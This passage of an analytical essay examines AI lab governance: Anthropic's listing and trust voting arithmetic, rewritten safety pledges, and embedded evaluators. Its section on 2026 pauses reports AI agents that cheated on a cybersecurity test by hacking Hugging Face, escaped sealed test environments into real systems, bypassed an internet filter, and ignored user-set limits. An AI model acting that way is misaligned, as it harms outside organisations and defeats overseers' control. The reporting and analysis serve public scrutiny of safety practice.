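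The trust still elects four of the seven directors, but one of those seats needs an additional approval. Whoever controls that approval can withhold it and leave the trust's directors with three seats, short of a majority.

Anthropic's registration statement acknowledged that its decisions under this structure might conflict with stockholders' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors still sought several times the number of shares on offer. This counts against the worry that investors will not buy into a company with strong guardians. It may also mean that investors don't expect these guardians to cost them much.

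### Counting the votes

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, reviewed Anthropic's registration statement two days after the company filed it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together could overrule the trust. If so, the power over the trust that investors once had now belongs to the founders and employees.

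Mowshowitz's reading is plausible, but the clause that would confirm it could not be found. The cover pages of the registration statement don't mention an override, and his summary of his main conclusions gives no vote count. The clause is most likely in the trust agreement. Until someone checks the wording, the number of votes required is also unconfirmed.

The share counts still show who could win such a vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists founders' Class A holdings totaling about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are about 34 percent of the non-voting stock and 14.6 percent of all stock, which implies roughly 5.6 billion non-voting shares and 7.5 billion Class A shares. The founders therefore own a little over a fifth of Class A, giving them about 11 percent of the general vote. Their special share adds 50.1 percent, for a total of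 about 61 percent.

The table assumes that the override is a general vote requiring a supermajority. It shows how much support the founders would need from the other stockholders, who together have about 39 percent.

| Votes needed | What the founders need from the other stockholders | Could the others do it without the founders? |
|---|---|---|
| A simple majority | Nothing | No |
| Two thirds | About 6 of their 39 points | No |
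| 75 percent | About 14 of their 39 points | No |
| 85 percent | About 24 of their 39 points | No |

At any of these thresholds, outside investors could not change the trust against the founders' wishes. The other stockholders could block the founders at any threshold above a simple majority, and more easily at higher ones. They would need a little over 33 of their 39 points at a two-thirds threshold, but only a little over 15 at 85 percent.

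Another possibility, which fits Mowshowitz's reading better, is that the override may require separate approvals from the founders' share and the employees' Class E stock, leaving outside investors with no say. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story, passed on a report that the employees' stock would break ties on some issues. A majority of the founders decides how to vote their share, so four of the seven could give the founders' approval.

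Employees would have to provide the other half, and the company has some influence over who they are. Rijo reports that anyone who leaves to work for a rival loses this stock. The rule keeps competitors from acquiring votes at Anthropic, but it also takes votes away from former employees who left in protest and joined another lab.

### When the founders have gone

Business Standard reports that the founders' control lasts only while at least three of the seven keep a minimum number of shares. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the special share. If only three remained, two of them could cast 50.1 percent of the general vote.

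The Class F share disappears once most of the founders have gone. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), another Reuters story, the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. Companies once used staggered boards like this mainly to resist hostile takeovers.

While the trust exists, a hostile buyer could win only the three seats that the trust doesn't fill, so the staggered terms would add little. They would matter if the trust lost its power. If stockholders then elected the seven directors in groups of two, two and three, one group a year, a buyer would need two annual elections to win a majority.

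Anthropic has planned for the Class T stock to disappear or change hands, and told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained that stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This gives some protection, but those provisions rest on Delaware's weak balancing duty.

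Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because it would then elect most of the board with no founders to oppose it. If the override is a general vote, however, the founders' departure would also make it easier for outside investors to use, so the trust could be at greatest risk from them when it is most powerful. These investors would hold most of the remaining votes, and Amazon's and Google's shares would gain votes as those companies sold them to unrelated buyers.

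### Workable or empty

Jesse Fried, who based his warning about guardians who can't be removed on Ben & Jerry's, thinks the stockholders' power to override the trust makes it workable. If a large majority of stockholders can step in, the trustees have a reason to be careful and investors have a reason to invest.

His argument is about protecting investors, so it depends on investors being able to use the override. After the listing, they need the founders to agree. The founders have reason to, because their own shares were worth about $141 billion at the offer price and a trustee who wrecked the company would cost them a great deal. But if the founders wanted to protect the trustees, investors could be left with no remedy except selling their shares.

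Critics who think the override leaves the trust without real power used to worry that investors such as Amazon and Google would remove trustees who got in the way of profit. The listing makes that much harder. If investors are the main threat to Anthropic's mission, the trust is safer than it was before the listing, at least while the founders stay.

The trust is less safe if the threat comes from the founders. They run the company, choose the other three directors, and, on Mowshowitz's reading, need only the employees' help to remove the trust. Hobbes's argument about the sovereign then applies to the founders and employees acting together. The override could also weaken the trustees even if nobody ever used it, because they may avoid a fight they expect to lose.

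The employees are therefore an important safeguard, but their response is hard to predict. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission and might refuse to help the founders get rid of the trust. But they also tend to own stock, and at OpenAI nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against a board that could claim to be defending the mission. Employees seem more likely to protect the trustees if the founders are dropping a safety measure to make money than if the trustees are holding back a product that everyone at the company believes is safe.

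Even so, the trust has some power. A director whom the trustees elect can demand information, vote against a release and persuade colleagues without anyone invoking an override. Removing the trust would be a public act by a listed company, and the founders would have to defend it to regulators, customers and their own staff. That would be much harder for them than quietly editing a policy.

### How the trustees have chosen

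In more than three years, the trust's most visible actions have been its appointments. The early trustees included Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, and Zach Robinson. TheWrap linked both to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and pays close attention to risks from AI.

Later trustees have come from other fields. Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. In January 2026, it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was leading the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Anthropic, 2026). Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July, according to Anthropic. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist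 Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

These are accomplished people with reputations to lose, and Bernanke seems unlikely to take orders from a chief executive. But Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the fields its trustees should know, and none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Such a body might stop self-dealing or a reckless deal, but lack the knowledge to challenge Anthropic's engineers when they conclude a model is safe to release.

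By October 2026 the trust's appointees to Anthropic's board were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis; and Chris Liddell, who had worked in Donald Trump's White House. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, and loops, who noted the vacancy, wanted the trustees to hurry.

The vacancy left six directors in office, so the trust's three could at best tie with the other three, who included Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, while Anthropic was preparing its listing, the trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others if he was free to vote. The trust's majority lapsed because the trustees had not filled the seat, not because a founder or investor had taken the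 majority away.

The founders can also learn whom the trustees plan to appoint. Zinner reports that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote and give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq requires most companies to fill that committee with independent directors, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Because the trust controls most of Anthropic's board, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption, and it has used it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Advance notice doesn't let her veto a candidate, but trustees might hesitate to pick someone she has told them she dislikes.

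There is no public record of the trustees forcing a decision on Anthropic, or of anyone using the override against them. As with Lohmann's central banker, outsiders can't tell whether this means agreement or caution. The trust's appointments are better evidence, and so far they show that the trustees can attract independent people but have been slow to use their full power.

### Giving the money away

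The founders have also promised to give away most of their wealth, 80 percent of their equity according to The Straits Times. Forbes estimated the seven founders' fortunes at between $19.8 billion and $20.1 billion each at the offer price, so the pledge would be worth roughly $112 billion in total and leave each founder about $4 billion.

If they keep this pledge, it will be one of the largest gifts in history, and they deserve a lot of praise for it. It is harder to interpret as a sign of how they will run Anthropic, because it is what Quek calls an installment cost and most of the money has not yet been given.

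Even founders who are certain to donate have mixed incentives. They keep only 20 cents of each extra dollar their shares are worth, so they have less to gain personally from cutting corners. But if they care about the causes they plan to fund, they want the shares to be worth more. If delaying a model cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, the seven founders would lose about $14 billion on paper, about $11 billion of it meant for charity. Generous founders could talk themselves out of the delay by thinking of the people that money might have helped.

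The founders' special share has no claim on profits, so they can donate most of their stock and still keep 50.1 percent of the general vote, provided enough of them hold on to the required minimum. Rijo also found two irrevocable proxies among the filed documents, which let chief executive Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities that own Anthropic stock, while the charities get the money from those shares.

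Anthropic has itself agreed to match donations to charity, and Rijo lists donation matching among the company's material contracts. Depending on its terms, employees or charities may be able to enforce that commitment in court, which would make it firmer than the founders' pledge. But it commits Anthropic to spending money on good causes, not to testing a model for longer or holding one back.

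## Safety pledges that companies rewrote on their own

Anthropic can change its published safety policies far more easily than its charter, because no stockholder has to vote on them. The best known is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop making its models more powerful if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that version with one that omits the promise. OpenAI has also made safety pledges that it could drop on its own. But in the summer and autumn of 2026, both companies held back some of their work even though no published rule clearly required it.

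### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the levels American laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if, for example, access to it would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe such as a biological attack. Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable feature, and stresses that the company adopted the policy unilaterally.

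Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective computing power (roughly, the computing power needed to train it without better methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests to raise the alarm when a model was still at about a sixth of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm could grow at most fourfold before the next test, so Anthropic would still catch it in time. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

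Anthropic's board could amend the company's Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish changes before they took effect. The trustees could not veto a change, and the board did not need a specific reason to make one. The policy also had an emergency provision under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic would first have to consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. This provision resembles a well-designed escape clause, but the board never had to use it because the ordinary amendment procedure was much easier.

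Anthropic had already made several smaller changes, which it lists on its website. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to provide the sixfold margin. The new version extended the three-month interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it first applied its level 3 safeguards. In May 2025, the month it applied them, it changed the requirements so that level 3 security no longer had to stop any sophisticated insider from stealing a model.

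Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change, and nobody would know about the late tests if it had not disclosed them. But it loosened the last two requirements just as they were about to matter, when a company has the most to gain from deciding a requirement is unnecessary.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for rewriting the policy. The first was that it could no longer tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

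The second reason was that governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. The third was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable national intelligence services, and that doing so would probably require government help. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

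The first reason is new information of the kind that can justify revising a resolution. The second is more awkward, because Anthropic explained in 2026 that it had always expected the later safeguards to need cooperation from governments, but its 2023 pause pledge contained no such condition. So the company had given the public a firmer promise than it was counting on being able to keep. The third reason doesn't explain the change by itself, because the 2023 pledge was meant for exactly the case where Anthropic could not provide adequate safeguards.

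Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Its test for "highly capable" is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

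| Situation when safeguards fall short | 2023 policy | 2026 policy, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every rival | Pause | Delay, unless it loses its lead |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

The last situation is the one that Anthropic thinks likely enough to prepare for, although it said that it had not yet arisen.

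In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. If Anthropic relies heavily on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. These are better checks than the consultation the trustees had in 2023, though the board could remove them by amending the policy again.

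### Whether one company's pause reduces the risk

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety pledges worthless. Whether Anthropic broke a commitment depends on what kind of pledge it made. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic changed the rule before the rule required a pause, and it followed its own amendment procedure. If the pledge was a resolution, the company revised it openly, but if it was a promise to the public, the board had no authority to release the company from it, even by following the procedure.

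Anthropic's defenders reply that a pause by one company could make everyone less safe, because careless companies would set the pace of AI development and the careful one would lose the money and models it needs for safety research. For example, if one careful company adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and two careless rivals add 3 points each, the total is about 7 points. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 6. But if its customers and researchers move to the rivals, and each then adds 3.6 points, the total rises to 7.2.

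So the pause backfires only if it leads rivals to add more risk than the careful company was adding, and nobody has a good estimate of that effect. A pause might also have benefits that the example leaves out, such as convincing legislators that the danger is real. The 2023 pledge applied only when Anthropic's own safeguards were inadequate. If the company was adding 3 points of risk because it lacked adequate safeguards, its rivals would have to add more than 3 extra points in total before stopping did any harm. The defence is therefore weaker in the situation the pledge covered than for a company whose models are already safe.

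Anthropic had also considered a version of this problem in 2023, when it wrote in a footnote to its first policy that a model's risk level should not fall merely because other companies' models are equally dangerous, since that would encourage a "race to the bottom". The later argument is slightly different because it concerns whether stopping would help, not whether the danger is acceptable. But the footnote shows that the founders had foreseen pressure from rivals, so by Holton's test that pressure was a poor reason to reconsider.

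### OpenAI's computing pledge and its clause on rivals

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

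Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI never published a revised pledge. If the reports are accurate, it did not deliver the computing power it had promised, and outsiders learned of this only because people left and talked. Outsiders could not check for themselves, since OpenAI had not said how much computing power it had or how it would spread the 20 percent over the four years. The pledge was an installment cost that OpenAI could stop meeting without anyone outside noticing. OpenAI's conduct seems worse than Anthropic's rewrite, because people who had joined OpenAI to do this research had no notice that the terms had changed.

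In the April 2025 version of its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

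A clause like this is more honest than a promise never to loosen the rules, and it gives outsiders something to check. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met each condition, and it faces no penalty for using the clause. Nobody affected by its decision could take a complaint to a tribunal, as the exporters who challenged the American steel tariffs could. If two companies both have such a clause, one release by a third company could also lead both to lower their safeguards without breaking their policies.

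### What the companies halted in 2026

OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had got into real organisations' systems. Both companies stopped some of their work.

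Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks. The pause covered the training meant to prepare its latest models for release. *Path to Astra*, a September post from OpenAI, adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a halt to outside cybersecurity evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

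OpenAI's second pause followed another escape on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped that run, and then all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set.

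A written rule may explain part of this. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to halt development of any system with "critical" capabilities until it had specified suitable safeguards, and in August it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. But the framework's requirements depend on what a system can do, not on security breaches, so the September pause seems to have gone further than required. Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay depend on its rivals, and neither covers a breach. In April, Anthropic amended its policy to make clear that it could pause whenever it thought fit, which left it free to decide whether to stop.

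### Restraint without a rule

Some people would give these pauses more credit than the pledge that Anthropic withdrew, which never led to a pause. In Fearon's terms, a pause sinks costs, in this case lost time and idle staff, whereas the pledge only tied Anthropic's hands.

But a company whose agents have just broken into other people's computers also has selfish reasons to pause. Another break-in could bring lawsuits and new regulation, and customers might leave. Suppose nine in ten sincere companies and seven in ten insincere ones would pause after such an incident. An outsider who had put the chance that a company was sincere at 50% should then raise it only to about 56% after seeing it pause. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, since no outsider had yet reported harm from the model. Even so, customers might not want a model that exceeds its instructions,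 and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time.

Without a rule, outsiders also can't tell when a company has failed to restrain itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta, California's attorney general, counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If he is right, it matters how many of the other 79 led to a pause, but no published rule specifies how many should have. Outsiders could tell that Anthropic's tests were three days late because its policy had set a date.

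The withdrawn pledge had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to comply with its level 3 rules, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research group GovAI, says such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers can copy a written rule much more easily than a decision a chief executive made in an emergency.

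The pauses are therefore better evidence of how the present managers behave under pressure, although that pressure was mostly to stop. Neither company has yet shown what it would do if a pause were expensive and nobody outside was demanding one. Anthropic's 2023 pledge addressed that situation, and dropping the pledge is a reason to expect less from the company there, even if its founders made it sincerely.

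### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. As a first step that needed nobody else's agreement, he committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which does this kind of work, warned that the idea might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

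Both companies at first asked for significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Anthropic then dropped much of this demand. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work. NDTV reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

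Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a company should evaluate it from the inside.

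OpenAI moved later and delivered less. On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
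| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the lengths of their projects. Apollo considers it essential that it may publicly explain the limits on its work. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

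Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports the main complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

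OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement AI companies signed in late September that asks for independent assessment. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord but not Altman's pledge. He still thinks it is worth welcoming because nobody forced OpenAI to do it. If he is right, OpenAI has replaced a strong promise with a weaker one it can keep, without announcing that it withdrew the first.

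These arrangements have one advantage over a policy on a website, which is that they involve outside organisations that can object publicly if a company cuts off their access. But the two OpenAI projects with known lengths end within months, and OpenAI could simply not renew them. Evaluators also can't stop a release. They can tell the public what they found, and the public then has to persuade the company or a government to act.

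Anthropic has been more cautious about the remaining steps in Amodei's proposal. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that it will bring in evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. That matches the 2026 version of its scaling policy, and investors can't complain that Anthropic hid it. By his account, the prospectus also says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and shows about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power against $131 billion in hand. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford to pause. During a pause it could still use those computers to serve existing customers, but it would be paying for a great deal of capacity bought for growth.
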